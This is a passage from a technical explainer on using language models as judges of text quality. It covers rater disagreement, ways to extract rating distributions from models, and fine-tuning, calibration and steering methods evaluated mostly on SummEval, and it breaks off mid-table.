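When raters are weighted by their accuracy, one rater can outweigh the majority. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that the two possible answers are equally common. The first rater says that a summary contains a factual error, and the others say that it doesn't. If there is an error, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If there isn't, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The odds are therefore four to one that the first rater is right.

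The assumption is plausible for a question like this one. The article either supports a statement or it doesn't, so a rater who misses an invented date has made a mistake. A judge would be worse if it learned to reproduce the share of people who miss such errors.

Slips are also common enough to distort a small set of ratings. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues wanted to exclude careless raters but keep those with unusual opinions, so they tested raters only on items with an almost undisputed answer. They collected 50 ratings for each candidate item and kept the items on which more than 95% of the ratings agreed. New raters had to pass an entry test and a training phase. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

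The remaining raters were right on about 92% of the checks. If three such raters independently rate a clear item, all three are right only 78% of the time (0.92³). Slips alone would therefore produce at least one wrong rating on about a fifth of the clear items, which would usually look like disagreement. The true share may be a little lower, because a few of the "wrong" answers could be genuine minority views. Even among a hundred ratings, a minority of seven or eight people, like the seven who answered that the woman with headphones must be listening to music, may mostly have made slips.

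But slips at that rate can't explain a split like the one over the parachute. When an item divides people evenly, Dawid and Skene's method still assigns it one label and counts about half of the answers as errors. If some raters hold a minority view on many items, the method treats them as unreliable and gives them less weight on every item. It would discount an expert with stricter standards for coherence much as it would a rater who wasn't paying attention.

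Two separate groups of 100 people produced nearly the same distributions, which shows that the split is a stable property of the item rather than a result of who took part. This is often taken as evidence that the disagreement is real, but errors can be stable too. If a badly placed word misleads 20% of readers, it will mislead about 20% of any large group.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right treatment depends on the task. They adopt a scale with three kinds of content:

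- *Manifest* content is directly observable, such as the number of times a name appears in a document. Disagreement about it is error.
- *Latent pattern* content can be defined well in instructions but still allows some reasonable disagreement, as when an image is ambiguous.
- *Latent projective* content requires raters to draw on their own experiences and beliefs, for instance to decide whether a text is sexist. Researchers should expect a range of valid answers and preserve it.

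By this scale, consistency in SummEval is close to manifest content, while coherence and relevance leave more room for reasonable disagreement. Kraus and Kroll give "What is a good meeting summary?" as an example of a subjective question. But their scale doesn't classify individual ratings, and they stress that subjective tasks also contain errors.

They also warn against using ever more detailed instructions to remove disagreement. In one study of television violence, researchers worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree closely, but on a classification that few viewers would accept, with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The same concern applies to procedures that make raters revise their scores until they agree, such as the stricter versions of SummEval's second round.

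To tell a mistake from an opinion, researchers can ask raters for their reasons. For the dataset VariErr NLI (2024), Weber-Genzel and colleagues had people label sentence pairs from MNLI and explain each label. In a second round, the same people judged whether the explanations, including their own, supported the labels. Researchers can then treat a label as valid if its explanation supports it and as an error if not, whether one person chose it or several.

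A distribution of labels also misses cases where a rater keeps the same label but for a different reason. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five people judge each of 225 SNLI items twice, first from a written caption and then from the photograph it describes. The raters gave a label and a reason each time. The researchers compared 850 pairs of reasons from the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement changed. In 157 of those pairs, the rater had kept the same label for a different reason.

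When raters saw the photographs, disagreement fell on 63 items but rose on 85, which suggests that details missing from the captions were not the main reason people disagreed. The raters' average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed on the caption and still 4.7 when they split three to two. Confident people can be wrong, so this doesn't prove that every answer was valid, but it suggests that many of the splits were between people who had made up their minds rather than guessed.

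SummEval contains scores without reasons, so this kind of check would require new ratings. Suppose two experts gave a summary a 5 for coherence and a third gave it a 2, explaining that it jumps from the guard's fall to an unrelated story. The other two could look for the jump. If it was there, the 2 should stay in the distribution, even if they would not lower their own scores for it. If the third expert had instead objected to a sentence from a different summary on the same page, the researchers could remove the 2, and a judge that was certain of a 5 would match the remaining ratings.

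## Getting a distribution of ratings from a language model

To get a distribution of ratings from a language model, researchers can read the probabilities it gives to the possible scores, run it many times and count its answers, ask it to state a percentage for each score, or combine the answers of several models. These methods can produce very different distributions for the same summary, and they may not show how readers would disagree.

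### Reading the probabilities of the scores

If the prompt is set up so that the next token the model writes should be a score, researchers can read off the probability it gives to each score from 1 to 5. Some probability always goes to tokens that are not scores, so they rescale the rest to add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{P(i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} P(k)}.$$

G-Eval, an early judge built on these probabilities, keeps only the mean of the resulting distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines whether the mean is better than the most likely score. Four language models compared pairs of chatbot answers, and each rule was measured by how often it picked the answer that people preferred. The mean did better in 92 of 120 tests of the two rules, across different models, prompts and types of question.

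Using the mean score instead of the most likely score helps mostly by breaking ties. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 in one dataset, the most likely scores were tied in 35% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% for GPT-4o. On those pairs, the mean was right about 70% of the time. On the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. So the probabilities contain useful information about which answer is better, but these results don't show that they match the spread of human opinion.

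The probabilities can also mislead in several ways. The most important problem arises when the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Its full distribution is an average over all the reasoning it might have written,

$$q_i = \sum_z P(z)\,P(i \mid z),$$

where $z$ is one possible piece of reasoning. Reading the probabilities after a single piece gives only $P(i \mid z)$. A judge might notice an abrupt jump between two sentences in a third of its attempts and give a 2 each time, and otherwise give a 5. Any one attempt would then look almost certain. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores on the nine-point scale had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it.

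Long scales cause other problems. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, but the numbers next to it only 0.002 each. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so about a tenth of the probability was missing when the model rated without reasoning. A five-point scale avoids both problems, but no scale is best in every case. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and small model, and each scale matched human scores best at least once.

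Errors in reading a judge's output can also be mistaken for real ratings. Wang and colleagues' program recorded the lowest score whenever it couldn't find one in a judge's answer, so a formatting mistake counted as a harsh rating.

### Running the judge many times

Researchers can also give a model the same prompt repeatedly and use the share of runs that return each score. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, G-Eval does this with 20 runs of GPT-4. Repeated runs capture variation in the model's reasoning, which the score probabilities from a single run miss. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* uses this method because its judge models' ratings were nearly fixed once the reasoning was written.

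Twenty runs give a rough estimate. If the judge's true probability for a score is one third, the share in 20 runs will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A score with a probability of 5% has about a 36% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear and any human rater chose it, the KL divergence is infinite.

The result also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. At temperature $T$, the probabilities become

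$$q_i(T) = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k q_k^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. If a model gives a 2 a probability of one third and another rating two thirds, the 2 would appear in 24% of runs at a temperature of 0.6 and in 20% at 0.5. Another common setting, *top-p*, removes unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, a model that gives a 5 a probability of 92% and a 2 a probability of 8% can never return the 2.

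Small changes in the prompt can matter as much. The *Distribution-Calibrated* study used three similar prompts to compare pairs of translations that people had judged equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 12.4% of these pairs as ties with one prompt and 37.6% with another.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each with identical prompts and settings to measure how consistent judges are. The table shows alpha between runs of the same model on two of their datasets. The task in SummaC is to decide whether a summary is consistent with its article.

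| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges gave very stable scores for coherence and consistency, but all three judges had low alpha on fluency. This could partly be an effect of the measure, since alpha can be low when nearly all the scores are the same. Apart from fluency, repeated scores from the same judge generally agreed more than scores from different human raters.

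Some newer models hardly vary between runs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges rate part of SummEval three times. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 gave different scores on only 8.6% of items, and two runs of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, differed on 24.6%. Two SummEval experts gave different scores on about 65% of the coherence and relevance items. Even if they had never differed on consistency or fluency, they would have differed on about 32% of items across all four qualities. Repeated runs of Opus would therefore show far less disagreement than the experts did.

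### Why runs are not raters

Even if a judge varied as much as a group of people, the two kinds of variation would have different causes. For human ratings of one item, the total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{rater})\big]}_{\text{within raters}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[y \mid \text{rater}]\big)}_{\text{between raters}}.$$

Variance within raters is how much each person's score would change if they rated the item again without remembering their first answer. Variance between raters comes from lasting differences between people, such as stricter standards or more knowledge of the subject. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 have a variance of 2. If each person would repeat their score, all of that variance is between raters.

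Running one model repeatedly is like asking one person to rate the same text several times, so the natural comparison is with how much a single person's ratings vary. SummEval can't be used for that comparison, because its experts gave second ratings only after seeing one another's scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing datasets lack repeated ratings by the same person and recommend collecting them.

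But a language model learned from text by very many people, so its probabilities might reflect the range of their opinions. For example, it could be less certain about a summary because readers like those in its training data would disagree about it. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model's ratings are more spread out on items that people disagree about.

### Does the judge's spread follow human disagreement?

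Wang and colleagues made this comparison on two datasets. For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of the human ratings and of the judge's distribution, then measured the Spearman correlation between the two. They used 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human judgment, and 1,000 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, which several people had rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table gives the results for judging without reasoning.

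| Human ratings | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, judge scores each answer separately | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| MT-Bench, judge scores both answers together | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MT-Bench, judge picks the better answer | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| HelpSteer2, complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
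| HelpSteer2, verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The correlations are weak at best, and there is none for complexity and verbosity. But even a perfect judge would not reach 1, because a few ratings measure disagreement poorly. Suppose people split 50–50 on half of the comparisons and 90–10 on the other half, and a judge predicts each split exactly. If two people rate each comparison, they disagree on 50% of the first half and 18% of the second. The correlation between the judge's spread and theirs would be 0.34. With three raters, it would be 0.48. GPT-4o's 0.27 on MT-Bench is therefore not as weak as it looks, although having few raters would not by itself reduce a real correlation to zero.

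*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled for emotion by three to five people who chose one or more of 28 categories. The study collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models with 8 billion parameters. For all four, the entropy of the model's answers correlated with the entropy of the human labels at between 0.20 and 0.24. A much smaller model trained on labels from the same collection reached 0.47, so the human disagreement was more predictable than the four models' answers suggest. However, some of the test comments may have been in the smaller model's training data, which would make 0.47 too high.

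Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought all four models' distributions closer to the human ones on average, but it didn't improve GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with human disagreement, which was 0.22 at 0 and 0.21 at 1. The model's answers became more varied overall, but not especially on the comments people disagreed about.

The shape of a judge's distribution can also be wrong. When readers form two camps, as with ratings of 5, 5 and 2, the distribution has two peaks. Wang and colleagues measured this by adding just enough probability to fill the valleys between peaks, then dividing the amount added by the new total. For 5, 5 and 2, this means adding one third at both 3 and 4, which gives ⅔ ÷ 1⅔, or 0.40. GPT-4o's average on the nine-point scale was about 0.01, and Llama's was at most 0.04. Even when these judges spread their probability over several scores, they nearly always centred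 it on one, so the result resembled one reader's hesitation between neighbouring scores more than a disagreement between two groups.

The distribution can still be a better prediction than a single score. On HelpSteer2, the earth mover's distance between GPT-4o's distribution and the human ratings for helpfulness was 0.75 points, compared with 0.87 for its most likely score alone. The full distribution was also closer on the other four qualities, and for Llama on all five. The improvement is real, since the earth mover's distance tends to favour overconfident judges when there are few raters, which would help the single score. On MT-Bench, using the distribution helped little.

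These comparisons of spread used small or older models, so they don't show how well the largest current models would do. Han and Kim tested newer models on SummEval and measured how much the scores changed between runs, but they didn't measure whether the scores changed more where the experts disagreed.

### Asking for percentages

Researchers can instead ask the model what percentage of readers would give the summary each score. This works even if an interface doesn't return probabilities, and the resulting distribution can have two peaks. Of the four methods, this is the only one in which the model estimates other people's ratings instead of giving its own.

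However, the model writes the percentages as text, so they needn't match the probabilities it gives to the scores. It may also round them to multiples of 5, which GPT-4o favoured on the 99-point scale, and rounding can turn a small share into zero.

Models may also be overconfident. The *Distribution-Calibrated* study considered asking models how confident they were in their ratings, but they were almost always highly confident. Confidence in a rating is also slightly different from a prediction of how readers will rate, because a model can be confident that a summary deserves a 5 and still predict that a third of readers will give it a 2. Anyone using a model's stated percentages should therefore specify whether it is to predict readers' ratings or report its own confidence, and check the answers against human ratings.

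### Combining several judges

A panel of different models seems closer to a group of people than repeated runs of one model. If each of $M$ judges returns a distribution, researchers can take the ordinary average or a *log pool*, which multiplies the probabilities:

$$q_i^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_i^{(m)}, \qquad q_i^{\text{log}} \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} \big(q_i^{(m)}\big)^{1/M}.$$

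The choice between an ordinary average and a log pool matters most for minority views, because in a log pool one judge can almost eliminate a score that another considers likely. In the previous example of ratings of 5, 5 and 2, judge A gave the 2 a probability of 28% and judge B gave it 1%. The ordinary average is 14.5%, and the log pool gives 6%. If judge B had given the 2 a probability of 0.01% and moved the rest to the 5, the average would be 14% and the log pool would give 0.6%.

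In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues used a log pool to combine six small models acting as judges, then compared the mean of the pooled distribution with human scores. When all judges had equal weight, the average Spearman correlation was 0.304, lower than the 0.341 for the best single judge on each dataset and scale. Learning when to trust each judge raised the pool's correlation to 0.383. But a correlation between means doesn't show whether the pooled distribution matches the spread of human ratings.

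Li, Yu and Li compared the distributions directly. On ChaosNLI, their panel of 32 models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, matched the human distribution only as well as two to four people would. A different panel of 32 models did even worse on 1,000 online comments, each rated as toxic or not by at least 50 people. Its error was as large as one would expect from 1.5 people.

The models' errors overlap heavily. If the errors were unrelated, averaging 32 models would leave about 3% of their variation. On the ChaosNLI tasks, averaging left between 34% and 44%.

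Choosing models that make different errors can work better than adding more models. On the MNLI items, the five most accurate models together were worth 2.1 people, and all 32 models were worth 2.3. Li, Yu and Li replaced at most two of the five and found a panel worth about 2.5. Across their tests, the models they added ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, while those they removed ranked between first and sixth. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

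Han and Kim tested whether judges disagree because their instructions are unclear. They used five judges and 400 SummEval summaries, with a fifth of the summaries for finding the unclear instructions and the rest for the test. They split the instructions into separate criteria, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, and ran the judges again. As a control, they also had Claude rewrite an equal number of other criteria.

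| Instructions | Alpha among judges | Kendall's tau with the experts' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069 but didn't bring them closer to the experts. Their agreement with the experts (tau) changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small improvement or decline is still possible. Rewriting the other criteria barely affected agreement among the judges, but those judges matched the experts slightly better.

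Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting may have made the judges agree on an interpretation that the experts did not share. The procedure never used human ratings, so it could not prevent this. They recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear criteria, then using a few human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. If the experts disagreed about what a criterion meant, making the judges agree on one reading would also remove disagreement that the panel's distribution should have kept.

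## Training a model to match the human distribution

An untrained judge's probabilities match the spread of human ratings poorly. Researchers can use existing ratings to improve the match by changing the judge's weights, correcting the probabilities it returns, or altering its intermediate calculations. On SummEval, any of these methods can appear to work even if the judge has learned little about individual summaries, because most of the consistency and fluency ratings are 5.

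### Fine-tuning on the human distribution

Chen and colleagues fine-tune a language model, meaning that they continue its training on new examples. For each item, training tries to reduce a *loss* with two parts:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,q) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\ln q_r).$$

The first part of the loss is the KL divergence between a slightly altered human distribution $p'$ and the judge's distribution $q$. The second is a penalty for giving the majority label $r$ a low probability, which is meant to keep training stable. Results were best with $\alpha$ at about 0.8.

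When raters disagree, the majority penalty pulls the judge's distribution away from the human one. If $p'$ were the human distribution, the loss would be lowest when the judge's distribution was a mix of 80% human distribution and 20% majority label. For ratings of 5, 5 and 2, the judge would then give the 2 a probability of 27%, although a third of the raters chose it.

Chen and colleagues alter the human distribution because a few raters give only a rough estimate of it. They train the model against the worst distribution near the observed one:

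1. Start from the share of raters who chose each score.
2. Shift the shares slightly in the direction that most increases the KL divergence from the judge's current probabilities. Keep them within a fixed distance of the original shares (0.25 in the final setting), and make sure that they still add up to 1. Do this five times.
3. Update the model's weights to reduce the loss on the shifted shares.

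Suppose the judge gives the 5 a probability of 80% and the 2 only 10%. The five shifts raise the target for the 2 from 33% to about 51%, so training strongly increases the probability of the rating that the judge underestimates. The formula never moves probability to a score that no rater chose, because the slope of the KL divergence is minus infinity at a target probability of zero. If all three raters give a 5, the target stays at 100% for the 5, even though a larger group might include someone who would give a 2.

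The table shows SummEval results for two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is how often the judge's most likely score matches the majority label.

| Training | Qwen: KL | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: KL | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 22.7% | 3.60 | 29.5% |
| Majority label only | 0.74 | 45.8% | 0.59 | 45.9% |
| Human distribution and majority label | 0.64 | 46.6% | 0.62 | 45.9% |
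| The same, against the worst nearby distribution | 0.52 | 46.6% | 0.51 | 47.8% |

Both fine-tuned models did better than GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which had a KL of 2.82 and an accuracy of 35.2%. But training on majority labels alone accounts for 95% of Qwen's total reduction in KL and 97% of Llama's. For Llama, adding the human distribution without the worst-case step raised KL slightly.

The gains in accuracy over majority-label training are also small. Qwen's gain of 0.8 percentage points is about ten items in a test set of 1,000 to 1,300, which could easily be chance. The preprint's abstract claimed an improvement in accuracy, but the abstract of the published version, *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes accuracy as "competitive".

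Chen and colleagues also randomly altered the human shares in the test set to see whether the worst-case step makes the method more robust. At the largest alteration, KL on SummEval rose by 0.09 for the full method, 0.10 without the worst-case step and 0.09 for majority-label training. The full method had the lowest KL throughout, but its KL rose about as much as that of the others.

### Two baselines for the fine-tuned models

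A judge that gave each score a probability of 20%, whatever the summary, would have a KL of at most ln 5, or 1.61, on any set of ratings. This is much lower than untrained GPT-4o's KL, and matching it would give Qwen at least three quarters of its improvement from 4.94 to 0.52. A model can therefore improve its KL a great deal just by becoming less certain.

Neither fine-tuned model had an average accuracy above about 48% over the four qualities, which a judge could reach by always answering 5. On the experts' ratings, such a judge would match the majority label on 89% of the consistency items and about 24% of the coherence items. It would also match at least 77% of the fluency labels, since a summary needs two ratings below 5 to have any other majority and only about 15% of the ratings are that low. Its average would be about 48% even if no summary had a majority of 5s for relevance.

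A model trained on the expert ratings should easily beat a judge that always gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues' model most likely didn't because they also included the crowd ratings, which are almost unrelated to the experts' and contain many copies. Lyu and colleagues later re-implemented the method using only the expert ratings, and their fine-tuned Qwen clearly learned to tell summaries apart. Its average score for coherence had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the experts' mean, compared with 0.41 without training.

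### Learning from one opinion per item

Fine-tuning on the share of raters who gave each rating requires several ratings per item, but Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have only one. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried data with one rating per item and data with several on judges that compare two chatbot answers and state the probability that a reader would prefer the second.

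For the first kind, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 comparisons and trained the model to write the share that favoured B. For the second, they collected a single vote on each of 50,000 comparisons and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a reward for each. The reward was

$$1 - (s - y)^2,$$

where $s$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the vote was for B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of readers prefer B, a judge that states 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 1 earns 0.70. The reward is based on the Brier score, so an honest probability earns the most even though the model never sees more than one vote on a comparison.

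The table shows the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of ten votes on new comparisons. *Temperature scaling* adjusts how spread out an untrained model's probabilities are.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Training on ten votes each for 5,000 comparisons | 0.097 | 0.114 |
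| Training on one vote each for 50,000 comparisons | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Li and colleagues conclude that many items with one vote each are more useful for training than fewer items with ten votes each. But the two setups also used different training methods, so the division of votes may not explain the whole difference. For Gemma, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, did better than training on ten votes per item, and for Qwen it did almost as well.

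The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering as randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned to predict variation in another language model's votes. On a separate set with three human votes per comparison, the trained Gemma matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is some evidence that the training carries over to human votes, but it does not show that the stated probabilities match how those votes split.

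### Correcting the judge's output

Output correction leaves the model unchanged and learns a rule that adjusts its probabilities to bring them closer to the human distribution. This makes sense only if the original probabilities contain some information about human opinion. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared both the original probabilities and the model's top answer alone with the share of people who chose each category. The probabilities were closer to the human shares in all six combinations of dataset and model.

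Temperature scaling uses the formula from the previous section, but researchers choose $T$ to match human ratings. A $T$ above 1 flattens an overconfident distribution. Temperature scaling can't change which score is most likely, so if a judge gives most faithful summaries a 4 for consistency, 4 will remain the most likely score for those summaries at any temperature.

*Dirichlet calibration* is more flexible:

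$$q'_i \propto \exp\Big(b_i + \sum_{k=1}^{5} W_{ik}\ln q_k\Big).$$

On a five-point scale, it learns five offsets $b_i$ and 25 weights $W_{ik}$. Each offset makes one score more or less likely for every summary. Suppose the judge gives the 4 a probability of 80% and the 5 a probability of 20%. If the offset for the 5 is 3 higher than the offset for the 4, and the weights leave the original probabilities unchanged, the odds shift from four to one in favor of the 4 to five to one in favor of the 5. If all the weights are zero, every summary gets the same distribution.

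Some methods use even less of the judge's output. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a linear correction from the judge's label to the human labels. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, the judge's top score has five possible values, and all summaries with the same top score get the same predicted distribution.

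Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, designed a correction for small sets of human labels. They first condense the judge's probabilities into one number $Z$ on a continuous quality scale. They then fit cutoffs that divide this scale into the ratings people give:

$$P(y \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_k - Z/\beta)}}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the cutoff between scores $k$ and $k+1$, and $\beta$ adjusts for how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality. A five-point scale needs only four cutoffs and $\beta$. With 20 to 320 human labels, the correction improved the average accuracy and calibration of six judges on two datasets. The correction can also include features such as length. All six judges rated long answers less favourably than people did, and a correction based only on the probabilities can't detect this bias.

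### A different correction for uncertain items

In September 2026, Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues proposed the NAPHA method in *Post-hoc alignment of LLM-judges to human judgment distribution*. According to Lyu and colleagues, NAPHA sorts items into three equal groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution and trains a separate small neural network to correct the distributions in each group. The idea is that a judge that is nearly certain may need a different correction from one that spreads its probability widely.

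Entropy alone may be a poor guide to which correction an item needs. A judge's 50/50 prediction between two scores might reflect an expected even split among readers or uncertainty about which score they will choose. The correction should keep the split in the first case and move the prediction towards what readers usually choose in the second. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) shows that, under its model, the entropy of the predicted distribution is exactly the sum of these two kinds of uncertainty. The study separates them by using existing human labels to learn how far to trust the judge on each item. On ChaosNLI, ranking items by the second kind of uncertainty was better than ranking them by entropy for deciding where to add human labels, but no better than a simple rule based on counts.

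Lyu and colleagues re-implemented NAPHA and also tested one small network for all items. The single network came closer to the expert distributions on all four SummEval qualities. For consistency, its Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.33, compared with 0.54 for NAPHA. This may be because NAPHA splits the 960 training summaries into three groups, leaving only 320 for each network.

These results test the original method only indirectly. Steindl and colleagues had the model state a percentage for each score, while Lyu and colleagues used the probabilities of its first output token and had to choose some training settings themselves. Replacing those probabilities with their logarithms reduced NAPHA's distance for consistency from 0.54 to 0.27, so its performance depends heavily on such details.

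Corrections also help on emotion labels. Inoshita and colleagues tested three, and isotonic regression worked best. For each emotion, it learns a separate curve that converts the model's rate into a prediction of the human rate. The curve can take any shape as long as a higher model rate never gives a lower prediction. Isotonic regression also improved the match between the models' entropy and human disagreement, which raising the temperature had not done for GPT-5.4-mini. But all four corrected models were still further from the human distributions than a much smaller model trained directly on human labels.

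### Changing the model's internal activations

An output correction has only five probabilities to work with, but the model computes far more about a summary than those probabilities show. Lyu and colleagues therefore intervene inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Their method, Human-Residual Steering, changes the hidden state after one layer:

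$$h' = h + \alpha V a(x).$$

$V$ contains a small number of directions in which the hidden state can move (eight in the SummEval runs), and $a(x)$ sets how far it moves in each direction for item $x$. The scale $\alpha$ adjusts the overall size of the change. The remaining layers then process $h'$ as usual and produce new probabilities for the scores.

Training goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on a summary and record its hidden state and its raw values for the five scores.
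2. Use a simple linear formula to calculate $a(x)$ from those numbers, and change the hidden state.
3. Run the remaining layers and score the new probabilities against each expert's rating with the ranked probability score (RPS).
4. Adjust $V$ and the linear formula to reduce that score, without changing the model's own weights.

Before building the method, Lyu and colleagues checked whether changing one layer could be enough to match the human distribution. They used each test item's own human ratings to calculate a correction for that item. Across 14 benchmarks, this reduced Qwen's average Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.565 to 0.179. In actual use, a judge doesn't have those ratings and must predict the correction from the text. The trained method, which does this, reduced the distance only to 0.352. The main difficulty is therefore predicting how readers will rate a text, since changing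 one layer is enough to bring the model's output close to a known set of ratings.

The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distances on SummEval for Qwen2.5-7B. Lyu and colleagues trained on 60 articles, chose settings on another 20 and tested on the remaining 20. The last row is an estimate for a judge that never reads the summary. This judge gives all five scores equal probability for coherence and relevance, and puts all the probability on a score of 5 for consistency and fluency.

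| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.786 | 0.590 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.512 | 0.622 | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| Fixed distribution for each top score | 0.477 | 0.214 | 0.294 | 0.404 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.473 | 0.209 | 0.288 | 0.401 |
| Steering | 0.414 | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.383 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.407 | 0.179 | 0.229 | 0.379 |
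| No reading (estimate) | 0.52 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.52 |

Dirichlet calibration was the best output correction on all four SummEval qualities, and steering did better still. Fine-tuning with the method of Chen and colleagues was slightly better than steering on three of the four, but the differences between the two on SummEval were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Fine-tuning also did better than steering on 13 of the 14 benchmarks and had a lower overall average, 0.338 against 0.352.

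Steering trains at most 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for this version of fine-tuning, but it isn't consistently faster. On HelpSteer2, the whole steering procedure took a little over three hours, while fine-tuning took three and a half to four. On ChaosNLI, steering took about four hours and fine-tuning less than two. Steering also requires access to the model's hidden states, so developers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

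### How much the judges learn from the summaries

Lyu and colleagues don't report results for a judge that makes the same prediction for every summary, but we can estimate them for one that is always certain of a 5. If about 85% of the ratings are 5, each summary has on average 0.45 ratings below 5 out of three. The judge's Jensen–Shannon distance from the human ratings is 0.364 when one of the three is below 5, 0.564 when two are, and 0.833 when all three are. The average distance is therefore between 0.12 and 0.16, regardless of how the lower ratings are spread over the summaries.

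By this measure, no method in the table does clearly better on consistency than a judge that never reads the text, and they all do worse than that judge on fluency. Averaged over the four qualities, Dirichlet calibration has a distance of 0.343, compared with between 0.32 and 0.34 for the judge that never reads. On coherence, temperature scaling does only slightly better than giving each score a probability of 20%.

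Part of the problem is the measure, since the Jensen–Shannon distance favours overconfident judges when there are only three raters. RPS does not, and the trained judges do better on it. On consistency, the untrained judge has an RPS of 1.093, and a judge that always predicts the average shares would have about 0.30. Using a fixed distribution for each top score lowers the RPS to 0.187, Dirichlet calibration lowers it to 0.182, and steering lowers it to 0.162. So about 85% of the improvement could come from learning that most ratings are 5, but the rest depends on the individual summary. Nearly all of the rest can be achieved using only the judge's top score.

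The coherence results are the best evidence that steering improves on Dirichlet calibration, because the coherence ratings vary much more. Steering lowers RPS on coherence to 0.554, compared with 0.655 for Dirichlet calibration. On relevance, the scores are much closer, at 0.467 for steering and 0.479 for Dirichlet calibration.

The choice of loss also affects the comparison. Lyu and colleagues trained steering on RPS but Dirichlet calibration on a logarithmic loss. When they trained steering on a logarithmic loss too, its advantage in Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.059 to 0.031 on coherence and from 0.018 to 0.003 on relevance. Across the 11 benchmarks with ordered scores, it fell from 0.027 to 0.008. Much of steering's lead on this measure therefore comes from the loss rather than access to hidden states. Steering's RPS hardly changed with the loss, so its improvement on coherence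 is real. However, nobody has yet tested Dirichlet calibration trained on RPS.

### Transfer and the number of labels

Steering and fine-tuning work best when the training and test ratings are of the same kind. Lyu and colleagues trained each method on one of seven benchmarks with five-point scales and tested it on the other six. The table gives the average RPS.

| Method | Trained on another benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark |
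|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.096 | 1.096 |
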